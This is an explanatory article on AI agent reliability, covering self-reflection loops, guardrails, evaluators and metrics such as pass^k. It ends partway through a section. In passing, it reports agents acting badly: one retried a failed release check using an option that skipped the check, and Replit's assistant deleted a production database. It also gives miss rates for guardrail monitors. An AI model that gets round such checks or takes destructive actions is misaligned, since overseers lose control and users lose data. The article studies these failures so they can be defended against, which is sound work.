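# Reflection, guardrails and evaluation in AI agents: what they add to reliability when combined

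## What are reflection, guardrails and evaluation, and what makes an agent reliable?

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over several steps. It calls tools such as a search engine or a company database, reads the results and chooses what to do next. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the instructions and tools, runs the steps and determines when to accept the work. An agent's mistakes can move money or delete files, so builders often add layers to the harness to catch them. In reflection, the model criticises its own work and revises it. A guardrail is a check that can block, change or escalate an output or action before it takes effect. An evaluator is a separate component, often a second language model, that judges finished or proposed work before the harness accepts it.

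### One refund request

Suppose an online shop lets an agent handle refunds. A customer writes that a jacket arrived torn and asks for the money back. The agent looks up the order, reads the refund policy and drafts a decision to refund $180, the list price.

In the reflection step, the harness prompts the same model to compare that draft decision with the order record. The record shows that the customer paid $144 after a discount, so the model corrects the amount.

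The guardrail acts when the agent calls the refund tool. Fixed code can compare the amount with what the customer paid, confirm that the order belongs to the person asking, and send any refund over $500 to a supervisor. This check is deterministic, meaning it uses no model judgement; other guardrails use a model to classify the action. When a guardrail refuses a call, the harness can stop there or return the reason to the agent and let it propose something else (block-and-revise). *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) advises builders to specify an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, but to restrict its authority like an untrusted service account's, with policy gates that the agent cannot waive. Reflection provides no such gate, because the model that made the error also decides whether to fix it.

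A refund of $144 passes all of these rules and may still be wrong. The shop may have sold the jacket as a final-sale item, for which the policy allows only an exchange. An evaluator that reads the conversation, the policy and the pending refund together might notice this. (An evaluator that returns findings for revision as well as a verdict is a critic.) The evaluator has to run before the refund is paid, when the loss can still be prevented, and it has to check the right evidence. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested agents on 507 business tasks, including refunds, and found that many failed attempts ended cleanly after valid changes to the database. An evaluator that read only the agent's closing message, or only checked that each tool call was well formed, would miss many of those failures.

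Roughly, a guardrail checks whether an action is allowed, while an evaluator checks whether the work is right. The two can overlap. An evaluator that can hold the refund also acts as a guardrail.

"Evaluation" can also mean testing a system before release, and the two meanings are often confused. In this offline evaluation, the shop might run its whole system on 200 old requests for which staff have already decided the right outcome. This doesn't block any actions or protect live customers, but it measures how the system performs, including how often the run-time evaluator is wrong. Pan and colleagues stress that the results hold only for the exact configuration tested, so a new prompt, model, tool or policy means retesting whatever the change affects.

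### Misses, false alarms and yield

Every check makes two kinds of error. A miss lets a bad output or action through, and a false alarm rejects a good one. Suppose the refund agent decides 900 of 1,000 requests correctly, and its evaluator misses 20% of the bad decisions and raises a false alarm on 5% of the good ones.

| | Agent was right | Agent was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator releases | 855 | 20 |
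| Evaluator withholds | 45 | 80 |

Of the 875 decisions that go out, 97.7% are right, up from 90%. But quoting only that figure leaves out the 125 customers who got no answer. When they are included, the yield, which is the share of all cases for which the system releases a correct result, has fallen from 90% to 85.5%.

Withholding a doubtful decision can only lower the yield or leave it unchanged. Raising the yield requires turning rejected work into accepted correct work. Here, revision would have to recover more than 45 correct decisions from the 125 withheld before the shop had a higher yield than with no evaluator. Pan and colleagues still count it as reliable behaviour when a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete and abstains or passes the case to a person. The shop can rely on withholding only if it has staff to handle 125 cases in every thousand.

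A stricter evaluator would miss fewer failures but raise more false alarms. How strict it should be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A second check helps only to the extent that it catches failures the first one misses.

### Average success and repeated success

The 90% in this example is an average, so it doesn't show how the failures are distributed. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark that simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, introduced a stricter measure called pass^k, which is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task, averaged across tasks. The older pass@k, from code generation, is the chance of at least one success in k attempts. It suits programming, where a test suite can identify the attempt that worked, but a refund agent usually gets only one attempt per customer.

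If an agent succeeds on a given task with probability p, its chance of succeeding in all of k independent attempts is p^k, and pass^k is the average of p^k over the tasks. With k = 8 and an average success rate of 90%, pass^8 is 0.9^8, or about 43%, if the agent has a 90% chance on every task, but 90% if it always succeeds on nine tenths of the tasks and always fails on the rest. Any other distribution of success rates with the same average gives a value between these two.

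The choice of layers depends on whether failures are random or recur on the same tasks. If they are random, a second attempt will often succeed, provided something detects that the first one failed. Retrying doesn't help with tasks that fail every time, but the shop can identify those tasks and route them to a person.

In practice, evaluators run each task n times, count the c successes and compute C(c,k)/C(n,k), the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. A task that succeeded in seven runs out of eight scores 0.75 for k = 2, 0.5 for k = 4 and zero for k = 8. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking workflows, adds the condition that the result predicts fresh attempts only if attempts are independent and identically distributed, given the task and a fixed configuration. Its results also show a large gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every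 time. Over eight attempts at each of 25 tasks, in one setting, a Gemini model succeeded at least once on 19 tasks but every time on none. An Opus model succeeded at least once on 17 tasks and every time on six.

Recent strong models fall between the extremes. Li and colleagues ran 18 models 20 times on each task. Claude Opus 5 had the best average, 66.5%, and a pass^20 of 47.5%. If every task were equally hard for it, it would have succeeded all 20 times on only about 0.03% of them, so its failures must be heavily concentrated on certain tasks. The open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B averaged 51.7%, but its pass^20 was only 10.9% and its pass@20 was 89.4%, which means it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on more than three quarters of the tasks. Failures can also cluster completely. On one group of tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests multi-stage analysis, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equalled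 its pass@3, so it solved each task either all three times or never.

Repeated runs do not replace a wide set of tasks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) separates uncertainty from the choice of tasks from uncertainty due to variation between runs. With M tasks and N runs of each, the variance of the measured average is (τ² + E[p(1 − p)]/N)/M, where p is a task's success probability and τ² is the variance of p between tasks. More runs per task shrink only the second term. Running the same fifty requests a hundred times each therefore gives a precise measure of how an agent does on those fifty, but may show little about how it does on other requests.

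### Four dimensions of reliability

Some researchers define reliability only as repeated success. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), for example, defines it as the probability that all executions of a task succeed. Engineers use an older, wider definition: the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) that this definition cannot yet be applied directly to agents, because nobody has agreed what counts as a failure, what mix of requests an agent will face or under what conditions it will work. They instead propose twelve measurable quantities, grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, four categories that recur in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields.

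Consistency means similar behaviour under identical conditions. For outcomes, they run each of T tasks several times, take the observed success rate p̂ on each task, and compute

C_out = (1/T) Σ (2p̂ − 1)²

The score is 1 − p̂(1 − p̂)/0.25, where p̂ is the share of runs that succeed and 0.25 is the largest possible value of the variance p̂(1 − p̂). With five runs, a task scores 1 if all five agree, 0.36 if one differs and 0.04 if two differ. Their example is an airline agent that approves the same refund request three times and denies it twice. A task the agent fails every time also scores 1, unlike under pass^k, so the score should be read alongside accuracy. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, completed 20.5% of the airline tasks with an outcome consistency of 0.76, according to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Other consistency metrics compare the agent's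 actions, their order, and the money and time it spent across runs.

Robustness is an agent's accuracy under disturbance relative to its accuracy in normal conditions. The disturbances are tool failures, changed data formats, and reworded requests.

Predictability concerns the agent's confidence in its work. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches the actual success rate. For example, tasks with 80% stated confidence should succeed 80% of the time. Discrimination is how reliably the agent gives successes higher confidence than failures. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task may be well calibrated, but its scores don't help decide which cases to withhold.

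Safety here means only that harm is bounded when something goes wrong. The score is 1 − P(violation) × E(severity given a violation), with severity weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high. In Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, violations occurred on 6.4% of tasks with an average weight of 0.6, which gives a safety score of 0.96.

That number also shows why Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score, which averages the other three dimensions. Safety depends on rare, extreme failures, which averaging hides. GPT-5.5's overall score is 0.89, and including safety would have raised it to 0.90, even though the agent broke a rule on about one task in sixteen. An agent that did the worst possible thing once in every hundred tasks would score 0.99. Rabanser and colleagues instead treat any deterioration in safety as a hard constraint.

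### What fifteen models scored

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA contains 165 open-ended questions that require web browsing, files and code. They used only 26 of the 50 tasks in the airline part of *τ-bench* because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. They ran every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it, to remove sampling randomness. They also wrote five paraphrases of each request, injected tool faults with a probability of 20%, altered data formats, and asked each agent afterwards how confident it was. GPT-4o, now an old model, judged the safety violations, which is a reason to treat those scores with caution.

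Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but reliability rose much less, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and almost none on GAIA. Agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied the order. They handled broken tools well, but some still had trouble when only the wording of a request changed. Larger models were often no more consistent than small ones, and sometimes less. Calibration improved in recent models, but discrimination did not improve reliably. On the airline tasks, most models' confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing correct results from incorrect ones, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. For most of these models, a harness that withheld refunds based on the agent's stated confidence would do about as well as one that withheld them at random. The most common violation on the airline tasks was a wrong charge or refund.

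Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the public leaderboard for this work, still listed the same 15 models in late November 2026. It does not include Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, so the findings cover no models newer than the spring generation. The Google scores below come from Princeton's *Provider* page, and the GPT-5.5 scores come from its *Agent* page.

| Model | Airline accuracy | Airline reliability | GAIA accuracy | GAIA reliability |
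|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.0% | 0.72 | 46.7% | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.8% | 0.81 | 52.5% | 0.78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.1% | 0.86 | 76.2% | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.8% | 0.86 | 79.2% | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.89 | 62.8% | 0.79 |

The apparent size of the lag between reliability and accuracy depends partly on the scale. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro, failures on GAIA halved, while the gap between the reliability score and a perfect 1 shrank by less than a fifth. The lag is smaller on the airline tasks. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports 60.3% accuracy and a reliability score of 0.81, so the step to GPT-5.5 removed 48% of the failures and about 42% of the reliability shortfall. For structured work like refunds, much of the reliability seems to have come from better models.

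Older figures from this project may be unreliable. The preprint's formula gave a consistency of zero to every task on which the runs did not all agree, an error Princeton has since corrected. The team also blocked several ways agents could access GAIA's answers during the test.

### High stakes and failure targets

Risk analysts multiply the probability of a failure by its severity. An agent that overpays by $40 on one request in a hundred costs the shop an average of 40 cents per request. An agent that wrongly erases a business customer's records once in 100,000 requests, at a cost of $50,000 each time, costs an average of 50 cents per request, though it errs a thousand times less often. Accuracy doesn't measure how severe the errors are. Rabanser and colleagues compare two file-management agents that both complete 80% of their tasks, but one sometimes puts a file in the wrong folder, while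 the other has permanently deleted shared documents.

Irreversible actions are harder to guard against because only a check that runs before the action can help. The shop can correct most overpayments later, so an overnight check or a second attempt is still useful, but neither can undo a deletion with no backup. Instructions alone are not enough, because an agent can violate them, as Replit's coding assistant did when it deleted a production database.

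How reliable an agent must be also depends on whether a person checks its work. If a person reviews every proposal, 90% success may be enough for a useful assistant. For unattended work, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan judge in *New Paper* that high-stakes use needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before unpredictable failures stop mattering, though they don't derive those figures. The best airline score in the table leaves 18% of tasks failed, which is 180 times the 0.1% failure rate allowed by the lower threshold.

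Established safety engineering sets stricter limits on failures that would do more harm. Aviation aims for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The process industries use the standard IEC 61508, which assigns protective systems to safety integrity levels (SILs). For SIL 4, the strictest level, Rabanser and colleagues give a failure probability below 1 in 100,000, while the range usually quoted for systems that rarely have to act is 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 per demand. The two industries' figures are not directly comparable, because aviation measures failures per flight hour and the process industries measure them per occasion on which a protective system has to act.

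A guardrail or evaluator resembles the protective system because it matters only when the agent proposes something bad. The evaluator in the refund example, which misses one bad decision in five, fails on demand 2,000 times as often as even the looser SIL 4 limit allows, and a rate as low as that limit is also hard to demonstrate by testing. But these targets cover only dangerous failures, so the shop needs 99.999% reliability for the few actions it could not undo, not for decisions about torn jackets. For some of those actions, a fixed rule can do more than a better model. An agent without permission to delete customer records cannot delete them, however often it misreads a request.

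## When does an agent improve its work by criticising it?

A permission rule can stop an agent from deleting records, but it can't correct a wrong refund decision. Reflection might correct it, and needs no second model or training, only more calls to the model the agent already uses. However, reflection can also ruin good work. Whether it improves the results overall depends on how often it fixes mistakes and how often it introduces them, and both rates vary widely between tasks and models.

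### How the loop works

Two methods from 2023 set the pattern. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, gave one model three prompts:

1. Generate: the model reads the task and writes a draft.
2. Criticise: the model reads the task and the draft, and writes feedback.
3. Revise: the model reads the task, every earlier draft and all the feedback, and writes a new draft.

Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the feedback contains a signal to stop or the loop reaches its limit (four rounds in the experiments). The examples in the prompts steered the model towards feedback that names a specific fault and proposes a change, such as replacing a slow loop in a program with a formula.

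Across seven tasks and three OpenAI models, including GPT-4, the method gained about 20 percentage points on average. Most of that gain came from tasks such as writing friendlier dialogue, where people or GPT-4 judged which version they preferred. On maths problems the gain was between zero and 0.2 points. For 94% of its maths solutions, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good, although about a quarter were wrong. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain on maths rose above five points.

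*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes a loop for agents that can try a task several times. After each attempt, an evaluator scores the result and a model writes a short note on what went wrong. The harness adds that note to the prompt for the next attempt. In a simulated household, a simple rule triggered reflection when the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. The agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 rounds, but the simulator reset after each failure. An agent that issues refunds can't take back a payment and start again, so it has to reflect before it acts.

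The evaluator's score often came from outside the model. Whether feedback is internal or external explains many of the later disagreements. Internal feedback is the model's own opinion of its draft, while external feedback contains information the model didn't produce, such as a test result or a database record. The refund agent that corrected $180 to $144 used external feedback, because the harness gave it the order record. Self-checking prompts and completion gates in coding agents build on the same loop, as do runtime rules that return a reason for a refusal.

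Shinn and colleagues tested the effects of written reflection and running tests, using GPT-4 on 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust. The agent solved 60% in a single attempt with neither. With reflection but no tests, it solved 52%, because it had no way to detect that a program was already correct and kept editing it. With tests but no reflection it solved 60%, and with both it solved 68%. Each eight-point difference represents only four problems, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

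### Early results without outside feedback

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, pointed out that several reported gains from self-correction depended on an answer key, which is not available in real use. The loop compared each answer with the key and stopped as soon as they matched. The researchers reran the loop with and without the key on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

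| Model and test | First answer | One round, no key | Two rounds, no key | With answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |

Part of the drop in accuracy comes from how the prompt asks for criticism. Asking a model to find problems with an answer implies that there are some. But accuracy also fell when the prompt allowed that the answer might be right, although for GPT-4-Turbo the drop was usually smaller with this wording.

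A reflection loop calls the model several times, so a fair comparison gives the alternative as many calls. New claims about reflection should still be checked for this. When copies of GPT-3.5 debated each other's maths answers, they reached 83.0% accuracy with nine responses, while a majority vote over nine separate answers reached 88.2%.

Self-criticism can also appear to help because the first prompt left out a requirement. One *Self-Refine* task asked for text that used 20 to 30 given words, but only the feedback prompt made clear that the model had to include all of them. When Huang and colleagues put that requirement in the first prompt, the model included 81.8% of the words in a single call, compared with 61.1% after the original loop in their rerun. Adding the loop to the better prompt lowered coverage to 75.1%. Builders should therefore fix the first prompt before adding reflection.

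### When repairs outweigh damage

Let *a* be the share of drafts that are right, *f* the share of wrong drafts the loop repairs, and *b* the share of right drafts it spoils. After the loop, the share of right answers is

a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f

The change is therefore (1 − a)f − ab, and reflection helps only if

(1 − a)f > ab, or equivalently b < f(1 − a)/a

As an agent becomes more accurate, it has fewer wrong drafts to repair and more right ones to spoil, so the limit on *b* falls quickly. If the refund agent is right 90% of the time and repairs 30% of its bad decisions, it can spoil up to 3.3% of the good ones before the loop lowers its accuracy. At 99% accuracy, with the same repair rate, the limit is 0.3%.

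GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 89.0%, so the loop spoiled at least 6.8% of the right answers. Spoiling more than 4.7% would have lowered accuracy even if the loop had repaired every wrong answer. With the answer key, *b* is zero by construction, so accuracy can't fall.

One way to lower *b* is to revise only the drafts that the critique flags as wrong. If the refund agent's critique is as accurate as the evaluator described earlier, it flags 80 of 100 bad decisions and 45 of 900 good ones. Revision then puts 45 good decisions at risk instead of 900, and it helps if it repairs more bad decisions than it spoils good ones. However, the 20 bad decisions that the critique misses are not revised.

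### Detecting, locating and repairing an error

Self-correction requires at least three abilities: detecting that something is wrong, locating the error and repairing it. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, measured them separately on 500 of the harder GSM8K problems. Li collected each model's wrong answers, asked the model whether its solution was correct, and then asked it to check and correct the solution, once without help and once with its own guess at where the error was.

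| | DeepSeek-Chat | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting accuracy | 94.0% | 66.4% | 70.4% |
| Wrong answers | 30 | 168 | 148 |
| Errors detected | 56.7% | 81.5% | 10.1% |
| Errors repaired | 16.7% | 26.8% | 29.1% |
| Errors repaired with own location hint | 26.7% | 15.5% | 12.8% |

DeepSeek, the most accurate model, repaired the smallest share of its errors. Li suggests that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. Arithmetic slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors, and a careful recheck can often fix those. DeepSeek's errors more often came from misreading the problem or reasoning badly. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The models classified their own errors, and DeepSeek's repair rate of 16.7% is based on only five repairs out of 30. The 95% confidence interval for that rate is 6% to 35%, which contains GPT-3.5's entire interval of 20%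 to 34%.

There is stronger evidence that the models differ in how many right answers the loop could spoil before cancelling out its repairs. For DeepSeek, which made five repairs, the limit is five of 470 right answers, or 1.1%. For GPT-3.5, it is 45 of 332, or 13.6%. Even at the top of its confidence interval, DeepSeek's limit would rise only to about 2.2%. Li never ran the correction step on right answers, so we can't tell from the experiment whether either model would have gained overall.

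Claude 3 Haiku detected a tenth of its errors but repaired nearly three tenths, presumably because it often solved the problem again from scratch when asked to check it. If it had revised only the drafts it flagged, it could have repaired at most a tenth. Revising only flagged drafts is therefore a poor choice for a model that rarely notices its errors. Li concludes that location hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek's repairs rose from five to eight with them.

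Telling a model that it is wrong may not be enough either. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) gave small models (1.5 to 8 billion parameters) the correct answer to each problem they had failed. Each model then wrote itself a hint that did not reveal the answer, and tried the problem again with only the hint. Accuracy rose by 4.4 points on average. Longer hints were associated with smaller gains, and many of them were repetitive or drifted off the problem. Detecting errors was therefore not the only obstacle for models of this size, though larger models may well explain their errors better.

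### Errors in a model's own text

Sometimes a model has the knowledge to correct an error but doesn't use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, isolated this by planting the same error in two places. In one version it stood at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. In the other it stood in the user's message. Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's reply) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

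Fourteen open-weight models without reasoning training were, on average, 64.5% less likely to correct errors in their own output than errors in the user's text. A model with a blind spot of this size might correct 80% of the user's errors but only about 28% of its own. The blind spot appeared even for trivial sums, which rules out a lack of knowledge as the main cause.

Tsui traces the blind spot to training. Ordinary instruction-tuning datasets almost never show a writer correcting a mistake. Fine-tuning one 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 examples that contained corrections cut the blind spot by 76%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut it by 89.3% on average, without any training. Reasoning models, which learn from long texts that contain many corrections, showed little or no blind spot.

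The largest change since 2023 is probably that reasoning models often check and revise their work before presenting a first draft. This leaves fewer easy errors for an outer reflection loop to fix.

The 64.5% figure applies to planted errors and shouldn't be read as a rate for everyday use. When Tsui took errors that models had made naturally and presented them as someone else's text, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share of errors they had the knowledge to catch. Pasting the agent's draft into a fresh message as another person's work takes little effort and is worth trying, but on this evidence it would leave most natural errors in place. The experiments also start from wrong answers, so they measure how often models fix errors but not how often they spoil correct answers. An agent prompted to doubt every draft might spoil as many answers as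 it fixes.

### Where later studies found gains

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five newer models without outside feedback, on tasks they chose because a second pass might help. One was SAT, in which the model has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. A solution can be very hard to find but is easy to check. They also used BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), an expert-level test. They published the shares of answers repaired and spoiled, from which *f*, *b* and the break-even value of *b* can be calculated.

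| Model and task | Accuracy before and after | Wrong answers repaired (*f*) | Right answers spoiled (*b*) | Break-even *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% → 93.6% | 74% | 0% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, SAT | 97.0% → 100% | 100% | 0% | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, BBEH open-ended | 35.3% → 47.0% | 22% | 7% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple-choice | 35.0% → 34.5% | 20% | 38% | 36% |
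| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH multiple-choice | 84.0% → 85.1% | 25% | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, HLE multiple-choice | 34.2% → 35.4% | 16% | 27% | 31% |

On SAT problems, the models corrected most of their errors and introduced almost no new ones, because they could test a solution against the formula. On multiple-choice questions, Haiku introduced slightly more errors than it corrected. The two Gemini models each gained about one point on these questions, but the gains are not statistically significant.

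These figures complicate Li's finding, because a more accurate model doesn't always repair a smaller share of its errors. Gemini 3 Pro repaired a larger share than Haiku on multiple-choice questions, but a smaller share on the open-ended tasks, about 9% against 14%. A more accurate model does have a stricter break-even point, as the condition requires.

Within BBEH, gains were larger on the types of task that two judge models rated as easier to verify (a rank correlation of 0.65), and small or negative on tasks such as recommending a film, where there is little to check. In the word game Codenames, Haiku changed its first clue in about 99% of turns and scored worse. Builders can easily monitor how often a loop changes the draft, and a rate close to 100% is a warning that the agent is replacing its work without judging it.

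Self-criticism can make an agent's answers worse even when they are easy to check. *Beyond Output Critique* (Rahmani, Wan and colleagues, 2026) includes the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, so checking a solution takes only arithmetic. After one round of *Self-Refine*, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on this game fell from 84.7% to 52.0%, and the model changed about 45% of its right answers to wrong ones. Its average over five tasks fell from 69% to 61% with *Self-Refine*, and to 55% with a form of *Reflexion* in which the model judged its own output. The average for OpenAI's o3-mini fell less, from 73% to 70% with *Self-Refine* and 72% with *Reflexion*.

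Rahmani and colleagues got better results with a different second step, in which the model restated the task as a list of its variables and constraints and then solved it again using that list. DeepSeek-R1 rose to 72% and o3-mini to 78%, while the much weaker GPT-4o-mini went from 30% to 54%. This may be because the model can check its second attempt against an explicit list of constraints, whereas an open request for criticism encourages it to make changes. If so, it would be better to ask the refund agent whether the item was a final sale, what the customer paid and which policy clause applies than to ask whether the decision looks right.

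*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a broader benchmark, also reports gains. It compared correction methods across several models, with about 100 questions from each dataset. *Self-Refine* raised average accuracy on GSM8K from 86.5% to 91.7%, but simply asking for step-by-step reasoning reached 92.0%, so the objection about fair baselines applies here too. The largest gain was on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where accuracy rose from 18.6% to 40.7%. The starting score is below the 25% expected from guessing among GPQA's usual four choices, so part of the gain probably came from repairing a poor first attempt. DeepSeek-V3, which Tie and colleagues class as a reasoning model, changed little in accuracy on most tasks when it used only its own feedback.

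*Reflexion* improved accuracy on all six datasets, by 2 to 8 points, when it had feedback from external tools. Without those tools, it lost accuracy on five of the six, including 18.8 points on GSM8K.

Differences in task, feedback and model explain most of the conflict between the positive and negative results. Reflection tends to improve results when the model can check its draft against a formula, a record or a search result, and when the first attempt was weak. It tends to make them worse when a capable model reconsiders an answer it cannot check. DeepSeek-R1's collapse on the Game of 24 does not easily fit this pattern. Most of the evidence comes from questions with a single answer rather than from agents working through many steps, and none of it covers models as recent as Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra.

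### When outside feedback is wrong

Outside feedback helps only if it is accurate. In their coding experiments, Shinn and colleagues had the model write its own tests and then ran them. Running the tests gave the model outside information, but the model still decided what the correct output should be.

When GPT-4 revised its code using tests it had written itself, its success rate rose from 80% to 91% on HumanEval, a Python benchmark, but fell from 80% to 77% on another benchmark, MBPP. The tests were much less reliable on MBPP. There, 16% of the programs that passed them were wrong, compared with about 1% on HumanEval, and 59% of the programs that failed them were right, compared with 40%. A false pass ends revision too early, and a false failure sends correct code back for an edit that may break it.

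The refund agent runs the same risk if it checks its decision against an outdated policy page, because the loop could change a correct first draft to match the old policy.

### More rounds of reflection

Extra rounds of self-criticism usually improve the work less than the first round does. In a *Self-Refine* task that required the model to include a list of words in its output, average scores rose from 29.0% to 40.3%, 46.7% and then 49.7% over three rounds. In Li's runs, GPT-3.5 had repaired 68% of its errors by the third round, but DeepSeek stopped improving after the first, at 20%. Li's runs again began only with wrong answers, so the extra rounds had no right answers to spoil.

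Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *REIN*, trained a model to reason, judge whether its draft was reliable, and then either answer or abstain, all in one response. They varied how many cycles of reflection and correction it learned to perform. The results below are for a 7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K.

| Cycles of reflection | Wrong drafts judged reliable | Questions answered | Accuracy when it answered | Yield |
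|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 93.8% | 90.6% | 85.0% |
| 2 | 8% | 90.3% | 89.1% | 80.4% |
| 3 | 6% | 88.4% | 88.1% | 77.9% |

In a separate comparison without the option to abstain, adding one cycle cut the share of wrong drafts judged reliable from 28% to 19%, and correct answers rose slightly, from 84.6% to 85.2%. When the model could abstain, adding more cycles meant that it judged fewer wrong drafts reliable, but it also answered fewer questions and got fewer right. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer fell from 90.6% to 88.1%. Greater caution alone should have raised that accuracy, so the drop suggests that the extra cycles also turned right answers into wrong ones.

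## What happens to a task when a guardrail blocks an action?

Unlike reflection, a guardrail can stop a bad refund whatever the agent decides, but blocking the refund doesn't complete the customer's request. Whether the request is handled correctly depends on what the agent does next.

### Four kinds of guardrail

Fixed rules, such as the shop's $500 cap, are fast, and the agent cannot change their result by arguing, but they cover only the situations their author foresaw.

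A trained classifier learns from labelled examples which actions to stop. Sun, Zhang and colleagues built one called Tri-Guard by training a 9-billion-parameter model on records of 5,288 agent runs (*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, 2026).

A prompted model judge is a general-purpose model that applies written criteria to each action. It can handle situations that no rule mentions, but it can also get them wrong. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a coding agent's guardrail that combines fixed rules with a judge. The rules allow edits inside the project folder and actions that only read files. The judge (Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the version described) assesses everything else. It first gives a quick yes-or-no answer that errs towards blocking, then uses written reasoning to reconsider only the actions it flagged.

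On Anthropic's internal traffic, the quick answer alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But the full process also missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, up from 6.6% with the quick answer alone. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Miss rates also depend heavily on how people phrase their requests. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test with vaguely worded requests, in which auto mode missed 81% of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority.

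The fourth kind reads the state of the outside system. For example, before paying a refund, the harness can query the payment service to check whether the money has already been sent. A judge can also use state checks. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the judge now receives a code repository's current status before any command that could discard unsaved work.

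### Block-and-revise, step by step

Suppose the refund agent tries to pay $180 for the jacket that cost $144.

1. The agent proposes a call to the refund tool.
2. The harness holds the call and runs the guardrail on it.
3. If the call passes, the harness executes it and returns the tool's result.
4. If the call fails, the harness leaves the payment system untouched and returns a refusal with a reason, such as "the amount exceeds what the customer paid".
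5. The agent reads the reason and proposes another action, which goes through the same check.

An agent might respond to a blocked action by looking for another way to reach the same forbidden result. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent failed a check before a software release and tried again with an option that skipped the check. Claude Code therefore returns each refusal with an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar design in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, where a separate agent approves or denies risky actions. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, after a denial the main agent has to find a materially safer path or stop and ask the user.

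Returning a reason also makes false alarms less disruptive. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action, and assuming independent errors, a session with 200 checked actions has a 55% chance of at least one false alarm. If every block ended the session, false alarms would often cause long tasks to fail. Anthropic reports that with block-and-revise, a false alarm usually leads to one retry.

The loop also needs a limit, and systems differ in what they do when the agent reaches it. Claude Code hands control to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and ends the process if no user is present. Other systems end the run as a failure. One experiment described below let the rejected action through.

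The safety of handing a blocked action to a person depends on how carefully that person reviews it. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Even early in a session, the testers stopped only about 17%, though people may review a rare escalation more carefully than a routine request.

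### Why the number of blocked actions misleads

A run can end in three ways. In a safe success, the agent completes the task without breaking a rule. In an unsafe success, it completes the task but breaks a rule, for instance by paying the right refund without checking who is asking. In a failure, it doesn't complete the task. An ordinary success rate counts both kinds of success, and a count of blocked actions doesn't show which of the three outcomes occurred.

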